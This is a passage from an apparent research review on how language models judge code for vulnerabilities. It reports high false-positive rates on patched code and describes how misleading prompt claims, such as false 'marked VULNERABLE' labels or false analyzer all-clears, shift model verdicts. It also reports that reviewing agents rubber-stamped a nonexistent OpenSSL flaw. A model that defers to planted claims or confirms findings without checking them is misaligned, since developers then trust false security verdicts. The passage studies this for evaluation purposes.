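For someone who has to read the flags, the high starting rate matters more than the cause of the small increases. Replacing the assertion with the neutral prompt would reduce GPT-4o-mini's flags on the 250 patched files only from 244 to 242.

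### Reassurance does change the verdict

The models did respond to some changes in wording. When the prompt stated that the code was free of the named vulnerability, the share of vulnerable files they flagged fell by 16 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. That range comes from the first version of the study, which covered the four models other than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the most extreme case, a model caught only 3.2% of the 247 vulnerabilities.

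Under the strongest reassurance, the flags that remained were more often about the right flaw. Opus identified the recorded vulnerability in 61.5% of its flags on vulnerable files, up from 54.0% under the neutral prompt, and Sonnet did so in 58.5%, up from 42.4%. So a reassuring prompt filters out some poor flags, but it also makes the models miss most of the real vulnerabilities.

High recall on the neutral question is also limited evidence that a model can find bugs, because a model that flags almost every file will flag the vulnerable ones too. When Sonnet correctly called a file vulnerable, its explanation failed to identify the recorded flaw more than half the time.

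Part of the difference between the effects of reassurance and suggestion must be a ceiling effect, because rates above 90% can fall much further than they can rise. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, a warning about missed bugs did not raise the average number of flags even though several models had plenty of room to flag more.

### Why single functions showed larger shifts

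On single functions, a violation-seeking instruction raised false positives by 7 to 37 points, well above most of the changes on whole files. The two results are partly compatible, because the increases on functions were also smaller for models that started near the ceiling. The four models that already flagged about 80% or more of the patched functions rose by 7 to 14 points, and the four that started lower rose by 15 to 37. Most of the difference left to explain is why so many models start with false-positive rates near the ceiling when they read whole files.

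Length is one candidate. The median vulnerable function has 96 lines in a sample of PrimeVul compiled by Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*. The median CrossVul file, with 707 lines, is about as long as seven such functions, and one suspicious line anywhere in it is enough for a flag. Suppose that a model flags a function-sized stretch of code with probability $q$ and judges each of the $n$ stretches in a file independently. It then flags the file with probability

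$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

DeepSeek V3.1 falsely reports a vulnerability in 27.9% of patched functions under the neutral question and 64.3% under the violation-seeking instruction. For files with seven stretches, those rates become 90% and 99.9%. The gap between the two prompts shrinks from 36 points on functions to 10 points on files, although the model is just as suggestible.

This calculation shows only that length could be enough. Models don't judge stretches of code independently, and neither study gave the same model the same code both as functions and as whole files. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that longer input doesn't make every model flag everything. It tested five small open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on samples from files that security fixes had changed, asking whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Recall differed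 between the models by as much as 80.5 points, so at least one of them flagged fewer than 20% of the vulnerable samples. These models are much weaker than current ones, and some of the difference comes from answers that gave no verdict, which the researchers counted as misses.

The explanation with the most direct evidence is the choice of model. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave seven models the same functions and prompt, and the share of patched versions flagged ranged from 44% to 84% across models, so starting rates can differ widely between models. How much this contributes to the gap between the two wording experiments is unknown, because they have no model in common. The closest match is DeepSeek V3 in one and V3.1 in the other.

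Mitropoulos and colleagues may also have found less difference because their neutral prompt was worded less openly. Haiku's drop under the weak hint fits this explanation but supports it only indirectly, because no experiment has compared the two neutral prompts on the same code.

Finally, any question about vulnerabilities may signal a security review, in which finding flaws is the expected outcome. Testing this would require giving the model a request that doesn't mention security, such as a general code review, and counting the vulnerabilities it reports anyway. Neither wording experiment included such a test.

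### How often newer models flag sound code

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did little better than guessing when Ding and colleagues tested them in 2024 on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. Newer models do better, but many still flag fixed code as vulnerable more than half the time.

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran their seven models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Half of the pairs came from vulnerabilities that someone had reproduced by running the code, so their labels are more reliable than labels based only on a commit. The models had to begin their answer with "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" and then justify it. Each model classified every function three times, and the majority answer counted. The table gives the results in percent. The rates for vulnerable and patched functions are calculated from the published outcomes for pairs.

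| Model | Vulnerable flagged | Patched flagged | Both versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 83.8 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 67.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 | 55.5 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.0 | 55.2 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 51.3 | 44.5 | 41.1 |

GPT-5.2's rate of 83.8% on patched functions is close to the 86.0% that Shahriar and colleagues measured with a different prompt and different functions, so its over-reporting doesn't depend on long files or on one particular neutral question. Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 separated the two versions best, with gaps of about 22 and 16 points between the first two columns.

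Over-reporting is common but not universal. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models on the same pairs. About a quarter of them flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version in more than 80% of pairs, while a smaller group cleared both in most pairs. Across all 68 models, 37 showed no reliable ability to tell the two versions apart, including some that flagged almost nothing and some that flagged everything.

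Common benchmark scores can hide this problem. Many papers report F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. When half the functions are vulnerable, a program that flags every function has an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 also scored 0.67, tied with Grok 4.3 for the highest of the seven models, but it classified only 11% of the pairs correctly.

Giving a model more room to reason didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.2 classified 6.7% of 90 pairs correctly with an output limit of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) and 8.9% with a limit of 32,768, a difference that could be chance. This result suggests that the ten-word explanations in the experiment on wording were not the main reason the models discriminated so poorly, though the two experiments used different prompts.

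*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports lower false-positive rates on a different benchmark, which has 150 functions in C, Java and Python. Of these, 78 (52%) are vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each flagged between 60% and 69% of the functions. GPT-5.4 flagged 55%, and Codex 5.3 flagged 50%, slightly less than the share that was vulnerable. False-positive rates ranged from 15% for Codex 5.3 to 46% for Gemini 3 Flash.

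The true shares of flagged functions may be somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out flags on vulnerable functions that named the wrong CWE class. Such a flag counted as correct only if the model named the exact class. C was the hardest language. Four of the six models had recall of at least 95% on C code but precision of at most 58%.

The researchers have a stake in the outcome. They built two specialized security models under the name SuperIntel, and one of them had the lowest false-positive rate in the comparison, 9.7%. They conclude that cybersecurity needs such models. The paper's counts are detailed enough to check the rates, but independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison before it is good evidence for the specialized model.

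The rate of false reports also depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 43% of the sound functions here, compared with 63.5% of the patched PrimeVul functions when Shahriar and colleagues asked it a neutral question. The two tests used different code, prompts and amounts of reasoning.

Pinzger and colleagues tested even newer models and gave them access to much more code. They ran Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 PrimeVul pairs, as agents that could search the repository and read other files. One agent looked for dangerous statements in a function, traced where their inputs came from and listed possible vulnerabilities. A second agent, which saw the list but not the first agent's conversation, had to use evidence from the code to confirm each candidate, rule it out or mark it uncertain. A function counted as flagged only if the second agent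 confirmed at least one candidate.

Even after this check, the models flagged between 23% and 61% of the patched functions, depending on the model and its settings. The best model, Opus 5.5, classified 42% of the pairs correctly. That is a clear improvement on the 33.8% reported for the best earlier system on the full set of PrimeVul pairs, but Opus 5.5 still got more than half of the pairs wrong.

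Lack of access to the calling code does not explain these flags, because the agents had the repository and could check whether a function's callers limit its input. The prompts were only partly neutral, though. The task was to determine whether the function had a vulnerability, but the first agent was also told to "hunt" for candidates. The rates may also include real bugs that nobody had recorded.

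### Why a fix often leaves the verdict unchanged

The fix to `set_name` did not change the dangerous `memcpy` call, and Pinzger and colleagues found that this is typical. In 113 of their 200 vulnerable functions, the fix changed none of the exploitable statements, and 58 of the fixes only inserted code. A model that looks for dangerous operations will find the same ones before and after such a fix.

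The verdicts fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 63% of all the functions that Cichoń and Dmitruk gave it. If its verdicts on the two versions of each function had been independent at that rate, it would have flagged both in about 40% of pairs and cleared both in about 14%. It actually flagged both in 53% and cleared both in 27%. Of the 68 models, 64 gave the two versions the same answer more often than they would have if their verdicts were independent. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on the text that the versions share, and the fix often does not change them.

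Numerical scores show the problem more clearly than yes-or-no verdicts. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) had small models score functions for vulnerability. One model gave a function in the C library cJSON a score of 0.307 before the fix for CVE-2025-57052 and 0.294 after it. Across 71 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, it scored the vulnerable version higher in only 30, with 16 ties. The model scored a randomly chosen vulnerable function above an unrelated harmless one 73% of the time, but above a patched one only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

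Some models may have information about the fix that their verdicts don't reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to rank the two versions of a function. On pairs matched for length, the probe ranked the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time. The six small models' written verdicts ranked it higher 50% to 57% of the time, with ties counted as coin flips. But a classifier that used only word frequencies in the code reached 64%, and the probe's scores tracked the code that patches add, so the probe may have learned to recognize added checks without detecting whether the function was safe.

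## When a tool or an earlier report says the flaw is there

A prompt can presuppose a bug even if the user never claims there is one. It may include a scanner's alert, a failed check or another model's finding, followed only by a question about whether that evidence is right. This matters because many systems have one model write a finding and then have the same model or another one judge it.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) includes a review prompt of this kind. The prompt tells the model to decide "whether each finding is real and exploitable" from the source code alone, and forbids it to run anything. The model can answer either way, but it reads the question alongside a claim that a flaw exists. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that such a claim may bias the model that judges it.

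### A verdict without reasons

Shahriar and colleagues tested the simplest form of this evidence by adding one sentence about an earlier check to their neutral question. In the explicit version, they wrote that an automated security analysis had marked the code "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE". In the mild version, they wrote that the code "did not pass" or "passed" the security checks that a project runs before accepting a change. Neither version named a line or a type of flaw, so the model had no specific claim to verify.

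The table gives the percentage of patched functions that each model flagged. The approximate values come from the published recall, precision and gaps.

| Model | Neutral | Marked SAFE | Marked VULNERABLE | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.9 | 18.2 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 38.2 | 19.5 | 43.9 | 33.6 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 49.4 | 23.0 | 67.6 | 26.4 | 45.3 |
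| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.5 | 51.3 | ≈ 84 | ≈ 67 | ≈ 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ≈ 80 | ≈ 81 | ≈ 86 | ≈ 74 | ≈ 90 |
| Mistral 3 | 83.1 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 90.8 |
| LLaMA 4 | 90.8 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 91.5 |

LLaMA 3.3's false-positive rate was 45 percentage points higher when the code was "marked VULNERABLE" than when it was "marked SAFE", and Claude's was 32 points higher. Part of each gap arose because "marked SAFE" lowered the rate. Compared with the neutral question, "marked VULNERABLE" added 18 points for LLaMA 3.3 and 20 for Claude. Averaged over all eight models, "marked VULNERABLE" added about 5 points and "did not pass" added about 9. Both increases are well below the 20 points that the instruction to look for violations added.

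GPT 5.2 showed the opposite effect. Its flag rate on patched functions was 11 percentage points lower when the code was "marked VULNERABLE" than when it was "marked SAFE". Shahriar and colleagues suggest that an explicit verdict makes the model suspicious, though they also list the cause of such reversals as unexplained. GPT 5.2 did not get better at telling vulnerable functions from patched ones, because its flag rate on truly vulnerable functions fell by about as much, from 90% to 81%.

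Mistral's response depended on the wording. Its false-positive rate was 14 points lower with the explicit "VULNERABLE" than with "SAFE", but 22 points higher with "did not pass" than with "passed". Its recall on Java and Python code showed the same reversal, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Shahriar and colleagues also measured how far the two versions of each cue shifted recall from the neutral result, using five of the six models that moved in the expected direction. Softening "marked SAFE" to "passed" reduced the average shift from 11 points to 4. Softening "marked VULNERABLE" to "did not pass" left the average shift at 8 points. On this evidence, vague wording makes a reassurance much weaker but leaves a warning just as strong.

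But that average hides large differences between models. Claude's recall rose by 16 points under "marked VULNERABLE" and by only 8 under the milder "did not pass", while DeepSeek's rose by 13 and 20. The average also leaves out LLaMA 3.3, whose recall rose by 17 points under "marked VULNERABLE" and fell by 3 under "did not pass". Including it lowers the average rise under "did not pass" from about 9 points to 6. So "did not pass" can be as suggestive as "VULNERABLE", but not for every model.

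### How much an earlier verdict should count

A reviewer who learns that another check flagged the code has some reason to be more suspicious. Bayes' rule gives the amount. If the earlier check has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, then its flag changes the odds that the code is vulnerable as follows:

$$\text{odds after the flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

For a flag from Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral question, $r/f$ is 73.1/63.5, or about 1.15. If half of the functions are vulnerable, a flag raises the probability that a function is vulnerable from 50% to about 54%. At PrimeVul's base rate of 3%, it raises the probability to less than 3.5%. A flag from an over-reporting model is therefore very weak evidence, and a second model should give it very little weight.

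Still, the second model may be acting rationally when it changes its verdict. The prompt did not state how accurate the earlier analysis was, and if a model can hardly tell the two versions apart, even weak outside evidence can reasonably decide many close cases. But its verdict is then no longer an independent check, so anyone who treats two "vulnerable" verdicts as separate opinions partly counts the first one twice.

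### Alerts that a model can check against the code

A real scanner usually gives a verdict, points to an operation and describes what is wrong with it. A model can check that description against the code. *Trusting the Tool* tested whether models do this, using 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul and eleven model configurations from four vendors.

The researchers wrote an analyzer that lists risky operations in a function, such as array accesses, copies and divisions. For each one it notes which conditions are certain to hold there and what the function fails to guarantee. They then asked models to decide whether the function contained a vulnerability, reasoning step by step. The code and the question stayed the same, and the notes came in six versions:

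- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the operations that the fix concerned
- only true notes about other operations
- a false all-clear, in which the notes on a vulnerable function claimed that the missing check was present
- a false alert, in which the notes on a patched function claimed that a check was missing

A false all-clear for the unpatched `set_name` would state that an earlier line compares `len` with the size of `name`. A false alert for the patched version would state that nothing limits `len` before the copy. A model can refute either claim by reading the function.

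The main comparison was between false and true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone could not explain a difference. The table shows the percentage of functions that each of the first four configurations judged correctly.

| Model | Vulnerable, true notes | Vulnerable, false all-clear | Patched, true notes | Patched, false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
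| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

The false alerts did not increase false alarms in any of the four models. The first two even cleared significantly more patched functions when the notes wrongly claimed that a check was missing. At least for deepseek-chat, a ceiling effect does not explain this, because the model cleared two thirds of the patched functions under true notes and so could have flagged many more.

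False all-clears did more damage than false alerts. They lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected by 11 percentage points. The share fell by 14 points for deepseek-v4-pro, but that drop was measured on only 29 functions and is not statistically significant. False all-clears also significantly reduced detection in four of seven further models, by 13 to 19 points. False alerts did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

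*Trusting the Tool* calls this asymmetric deference. Deference here means that a false note moves verdicts toward its own claim, relative to true notes about the same operations:

$$\Delta_{\text{all-clear}} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{false all-clear}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{true notes})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{alert}} = P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{false alert}) - P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{true notes})$$

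The asymmetry is $\Delta_{\text{all-clear}} - \Delta_{\text{alert}}$, which is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results for the first four configurations, then fixed their prediction before running the other seven. The average asymmetry in those seven was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False all-clears moved verdicts 11 points toward "safe", while false alerts moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". One model, kimi-k2.6, followed neither kind of note, probably because it flagged most functions regardless of the notes.

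The written answers suggest a reason. deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alerts but only 28% of the false all-clears. An alert about a missing check directs the model to a specific operation, where it often finds the check, while an all-clear gives it a reason to stop looking. When the researchers asked the same model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false all-clears and 79% of the false alerts, so it could usually detect both when asked to check. Proving that a check is absent can also be harder than finding one that is present, so this explanation is incomplete.

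### Why the two experiments disagree

Claude and LLaMA 3.3 flagged many more patched functions when given a false "marked VULNERABLE" label, whereas some models flagged fewer when given a false alert about a missing check. The most likely explanation is that the alert named something the models could look for in the code, while a bare verdict could only make them more or less inclined to flag it.

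The experiments also used different models, and Shahriar and colleagues left almost no room for written reasoning, while *Trusting the Tool* asked for step-by-step analysis. Giving one model both a bare verdict and a specific alert about the same function would settle the question, but neither study did this.

*Trusting the Tool* reports a smaller test, run before its main experiment, in which deepseek-chat audited 30 pairs of functions and then reconsidered its verdicts in light of the analyzer's concerns. The model changed seven verdicts, and in five of those cases it falsely flagged a patched function that it had correctly cleared. The concerns were true statements about what the function did not guarantee, so the model could not refute them by finding a check. It had to judge whether they mattered, and it usually judged wrongly. Thirty pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but many bogus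 reports may likewise draw a false conclusion about security from an accurate observation about the code.

### Reassurance in code-smell detection

A reassuring claim also had a strong effect in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, which covers code quality problems rather than vulnerabilities. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, changed roughly 40% to 72% of their verdicts when the wording changed.

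All three misleading prompts claimed the code was clean. The strongest said that a static analysis tool had already passed the code with no warnings, so the code smell was "definitely absent". Under that prompt, neither model found any real cases of feature envy, a smell in which a method relies too much on another class's data.

None of the prompts claimed that a smell was present, so the study doesn't measure how readily a model confirms a false alert. The prompts also told the model to answer "none", so some of the changes may come from following that instruction rather than believing the tool.

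The flip rates also partly reflect over-reporting. Qwen changed 72.6% of its feature-envy verdicts under each of the three prompts and agreed with the prompt every time. This implies that it had reported the smell in about 73% of the samples under the neutral prompt, although only about 18% of the study's samples contained one. Many of the changed verdicts were therefore false alarms that became correct because Qwen agreed with the prompt.

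### "Please confirm this report"

If a report gives only a verdict, a model's agreement with it is weak evidence, because several models flag more sound code after reading such a verdict and GPT 5.2 flags less of both sound and flawed code. If the report names an operation and a missing check, the model can examine that claim and may well find that it is wrong. But the false alerts in *Trusting the Tool* were easy to refute from a single function. If a report claimed instead that a distant caller passes an attacker-controlled name to `set_name`, nothing in `set_name` itself would contradict it.

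A false report can survive many reviewers. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The agents reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decrypt a message by observing how a program reacts to altered versions of it. All ten dedicated reviewing agents confirmed the flaw. Agarwal counts more than 80 agents that endorsed it in all, including some assigned to attack the claim. Another agent with a fresh context then compiled OpenSSL, tested it, and found that the flaw did not exist. We can't tell from one case whether the agents deferred to the report or would all have made the same mistake without it, but either way their agreement was not good evidence that the flaw existed.

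Models that check other models' work often lean toward accepting it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review mostly about grading mathematical answers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites a specialized grader with the opposite tendency, which accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

In security work, a second model can remove some false findings. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, ran an attacking agent with and without a stage in which a model verified its findings. Median precision was 47% with that stage and 35% without it. The verifier did more than agree with the agent, but in a typical run over half of the findings it passed were still wrong. The tests used deliberately vulnerable practice systems, so the rates may not apply to ordinary software.

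A model's rejection isn't reliable either. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, models reviewed their own reports. Later review found that six of the nine reports GPT-5.6 Sol dropped were correct, as were 40 of the 61 Kimi K3 dropped, though 18 of Kimi's had no recorded verdict. In the claim-by-claim test in *Trusting the Tool*, deepseek-chat wrongly refuted 45% of the analyzer's true concerns when asked to verify them.

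A yes-or-no request for confirmation also leaves out the answer that the code has a different flaw. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) notes that an agent may correctly reject the reason given in an alert and still find another, real flaw in the same code path. For example, a model asked to confirm a race condition in the original `set_name` should reject the report but still flag the buffer overflow.

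## How a model justifies a flaw that is not there

When a model flags a patched file, it usually points to a line and describes a specific flaw there. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 of these explanations by hand in *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), the later version of the study by Mitropoulos and colleagues. They found that 181 (75%) described a flaw that did not exist. The other 59 described real bugs, though not the ones the patches had fixed.

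### The audit of 240 flags

All 240 flags came from the neutral prompt, so no user had claimed that the files contained a bug. The researchers sampled ten flags for each combination of model and weakness class, or 40 for each of the six models. They first decided whether each flag described a real bug, then sorted the false ones by cause.

| Cause | Share of the 181 false flags |
|---|---|
| The model missed a bounds check, or code that makes input harmless | 40% |
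| The model made a false claim about what the code does | 39% |
| The model wrongly assumed that an attacker controls a value | 19% |
| The model flagged a risky function by its name | 13% |
| The model missed a protection that a framework provides | 9% |

The shares add up to 120% because some flags had more than one cause. If every false flag had at least one of these causes, at most about a fifth had two or more.

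### Missing a check that is there

GPT-4o-mini flagged one file even though the project's own macro checked the bounds. A macro is a name that the compiler replaces with a piece of code. The patched `set_name` could hide its check in the same way:

```c
#define REQUIRE_ROOM(buf, n) \
    do { if ((n) >= sizeof(buf)) return; } while (0)

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
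    REQUIRE_ROOM(u->name, len);
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);
    u->name[len] = '\0';
}
```

Like the earlier version, this one rejects long names, but it has no visible `if` before the `memcpy`. A reviewer has to read the macro's definition to know that the copy is safe. In C, that definition is often in another file, in which case a model given only this file can infer what the macro does only from its name.

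*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) describes similar mistakes in models with extra training on vulnerability data. In their false alarms, the models often cited a missing check without establishing whether the code needed it or whether another function performed it. A language model classified these errors, so the evidence is weaker than evidence from a manual audit.

Some false reports occur because the model follows the code through too few functions. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) lists this as a major source of false positives for both language models and traditional analyzers. One of its examples is a memory-leak warning from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such a warning is false if, for example, one function allocates the memory and another frees it.

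### Misreading what the code does

Claude Opus 4.5 reported an integer overflow in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program. The code multiplies a width by a height:

```c
typedef unsigned __int64 MagickSizeType;
size_t width, height;
...
(MagickSizeType) width*height
```

An integer overflow happens when a result is too large for its type. On a 32-bit machine, `size_t` has 32 bits and can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. If width and height are both 65,536, their product is 4,294,967,296, one more than the maximum, and the program would store 0. A program that reserved memory for 0 pixels and then wrote the whole image into it would have a serious vulnerability.

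`MagickSizeType` has 64 bits, so the result depends on when the program converts to it. Opus claimed that the program multiplies first, in 32 bits, and converts the result afterwards. That would be true of this expression:

```c
(MagickSizeType) (width*height)
```

But without the parentheses, C applies the conversion to `width` alone, before it multiplies. The compiler reads the original expression as follows:

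```c
((MagickSizeType) width) * height
```

C then widens `height` to match, and the multiplication takes place in 64 bits. The largest possible product of two 32-bit numbers is

$$(2^{32}-1)^2 = 2^{64} - 2^{33} + 1 < 2^{64}$$

so the result always fits. On a 64-bit machine both types normally have 64 bits, and the order of the two steps makes no difference. An overflow there would require an image of at least $2^{64}$ pixels, or about 18 billion billion.

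The explanation is plausible because programmers do sometimes convert too late, and the resulting overflows are a well-known kind of vulnerability. More context would not have helped Opus avoid the mistake, because it already had the types and the expression, and the rest follows from the rules of C.

### Assuming that an attacker controls a value

SQL injection and cross-site scripting require a value that an attacker can influence. Models wrongly assumed that an attacker could influence the value in 19% of all false flags, and in 32% of the false flags about injection.

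*Sifting the Noise* gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs for testing security scanners. In simplified form, the program does this:

```java
String param = cookie.getValue();    // the user controls this
int num = 106;
String bar = (7 * 18) + num > 200
        ? "This_should_always_happen"
        : param;
String sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name='" + bar + "'";
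```

A model without tools reported an SQL injection, claiming that `bar` could receive the value from the cookie. However, the code gives `bar` a fixed text if 7 × 18 + 106 is greater than 200. The sum is 232, so `bar` always receives the fixed text. An agent that could search the code worked out the sum and rejected the alert.

Real programs seldom contain conditions as artificial as this one, but a configuration file or an earlier line often fixes a value that looks variable, and a reviewer has to trace the value to find out. In other programs from the same benchmark, helper classes that the model hadn't seen determined where the value came from, and the model assumed that it came from the user. That assumption is a sensible precaution when a reviewer can't see the helper class, but it becomes a false report when the reviewer states it as a fact.

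### Risky names and unseen frameworks

Some functions have a bad reputation, and a model may flag them wherever they appear. For example:

```c
char role[16];
strcpy(role, "guest");
```

`strcpy` copies text without checking whether the destination has room, so many coding guidelines forbid it. Here the text always takes six bytes and the destination has 16, so no input can cause an overflow, and the call is not a vulnerability even though it may break a guideline.

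A framework's protection is easy to miss because it may leave no trace in the file. This component displays a user's comment with React, a JavaScript library for building web pages:

```jsx
function Comment({ text }) {
    return <p>{text}</p>;
}
```

React treats text in braces as plain characters, so if someone posts a script as a comment, the browser displays it and doesn't run it. This behavior isn't visible in the component, so to a reviewer who doesn't know about it, the code seems to place untrusted text directly into a page, which would be cross-site scripting.

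### Flags that describe real bugs

Claude Opus 4.5 produced 23 of the 59 real findings on patched files. Those 23 were 57.5% of its 40 flags in the sample, compared with 18% (36 of 200) for the other five models together. Because 40 flags is a small sample, the true share for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 73%, but even the low end is far above the average of the others.

In OpenJPEG, a library for JPEG 2000 images, Opus flagged a call to `fscanf`, a C function that reads formatted input, in the function `pgxtoimage`. Gentoo's *openjpeg* (2017) reports that Agostino Sarubbo discovered this overflow in August 2017 with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Rouault's fix, *CVE-2017-14041.patch* (2017), changed a single line.

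The same mistake remained in related OpenJPEG code until the following year, when Lefeuvre (2018) corrected it in *CVE-2017-17480.patch*. The format string began with `PG%[ \t]`, in which `%[ \t]` stores a run of spaces and tabs of any length in an array. An image file with enough spaces would make the program write past the end of the array. Adding a number after the percent sign limits how many characters are stored.

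The dataset labeled the file as patched because the developers had fixed a different vulnerability in it, so this correct finding counted as a false positive. The measured false-positive rates are therefore upper bounds, and they can overstate the true rates most for the most capable models. Opus's flags on these files included more real bugs than false alarms.

It's harder to say whether Opus would find such bugs in new code. The OpenJPEG flaw had been public for years, and the model's training data may include the fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave the models the contents of each file without the file or project name, but they acknowledge that a model might still recognize the code.

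The audit may also have missed some real bugs. The researchers describe the 59 as bugs that the developers later fixed, so the 181 they counted as false could include a real bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A model can also give a false explanation when its verdict is right. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked explanations for vulnerable files and found that 46% to 71% of them, depending on the model, failed to identify the recorded vulnerability. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest share of failures. Opus had the lowest and was the only model that named the right flaw more than half the time.

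Some of these explanations probably describe other real bugs. The vulnerable and patched versions of a file differ in only a few lines, so most unrelated bugs appear in both. If 57.5% of Opus's off-target explanations described real bugs, as they did on the patched files, then about 20% of its flags on vulnerable files would be based on a flaw that does not exist. The researchers did not check this directly.

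Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning in more detail in *Beyond True or False*. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text. The real flaw was an out-of-bounds read at a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as "good practice". A developer who trusted the explanation would have rewritten the `sprintf` call and left the vulnerability in place.

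To measure how often this happens, the researchers tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, on the vulnerable and patched versions of code with 114 known vulnerabilities. Human experts had verified the cause of each vulnerability. The models received the code with related functions and type definitions, and had to say whether it was vulnerable and give the root cause. One prompt was general, while another named the CWE class and asked whether the code had a flaw of that kind.

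GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with the verified one. It marked a mismatch if the model gave a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable or check, left out an essential step, or gave only a generic explanation. Differences in wording did not count as mismatches. The researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's 4,560 judgments by hand and found errors in 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches.

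Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. The other study found 46% to 71%, but the two figures measure different things. Ten models judging 114 vulnerabilities under two prompts could give at most 2,280 correct verdicts on vulnerable code, so the 2,394 must include cases where a model correctly cleared patched code, which doesn't require identifying a flaw. The models also saw selected functions with their context instead of whole files.

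The share of correct verdicts with wrong reasoning was 34.6% under the general prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the right class of weakness. Asking about a specific type of flaw can therefore improve a model's reasoning, at least if the type is correct and the question still allows the answer "no".

Each model, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of the pairs, so they rarely gave a full, correct account of a vulnerability and its fix. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model that identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time. That doesn't follow, because the failures include pairs where the model never identified the vulnerability.

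The kinds of error were similar to those in the manual audit. GPT-5 sorted 2,846 mismatches into twelve categories, and its agreement with human labels was substantial but imperfect. Common errors included ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as an existing check, and misunderstanding the logic inside a single function. Invented variables and function calls were less common, so the models mostly drew false conclusions from code that existed.

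Even correct reasoning could fail after superficial changes to the code. Lu and colleagues took 100 small test programs and changed them in ways that left the flaw intact, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. Under the general prompt, the average F1 score for reasoning fell by about 27 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69% to 23%. The researchers had also removed comments and function names that gave the flaw away, which may account for part of the drop, although a model that had understood the flaw should not need such hints.

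### A reason that changed with the verdict

GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under the neutral question and when the prompt named a junior developer as the author, but called them vulnerable when the prompt named a principal security engineer. Shahriar and colleagues compared its new explanations with the recorded flaws. Two were right, two were partly right and five were clearly wrong.

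One of the five concerned a function that processes saved machine-learning models. The function assumes that certain definitions in a model's file have unique names and checks this with an assertion, a test that halts the program if it fails. OSV's *CVE-2022-23565* (2022) describes a matching vulnerability in the machine-learning framework TensorFlow, where an attacker can crash the program with a file that contains duplicates.

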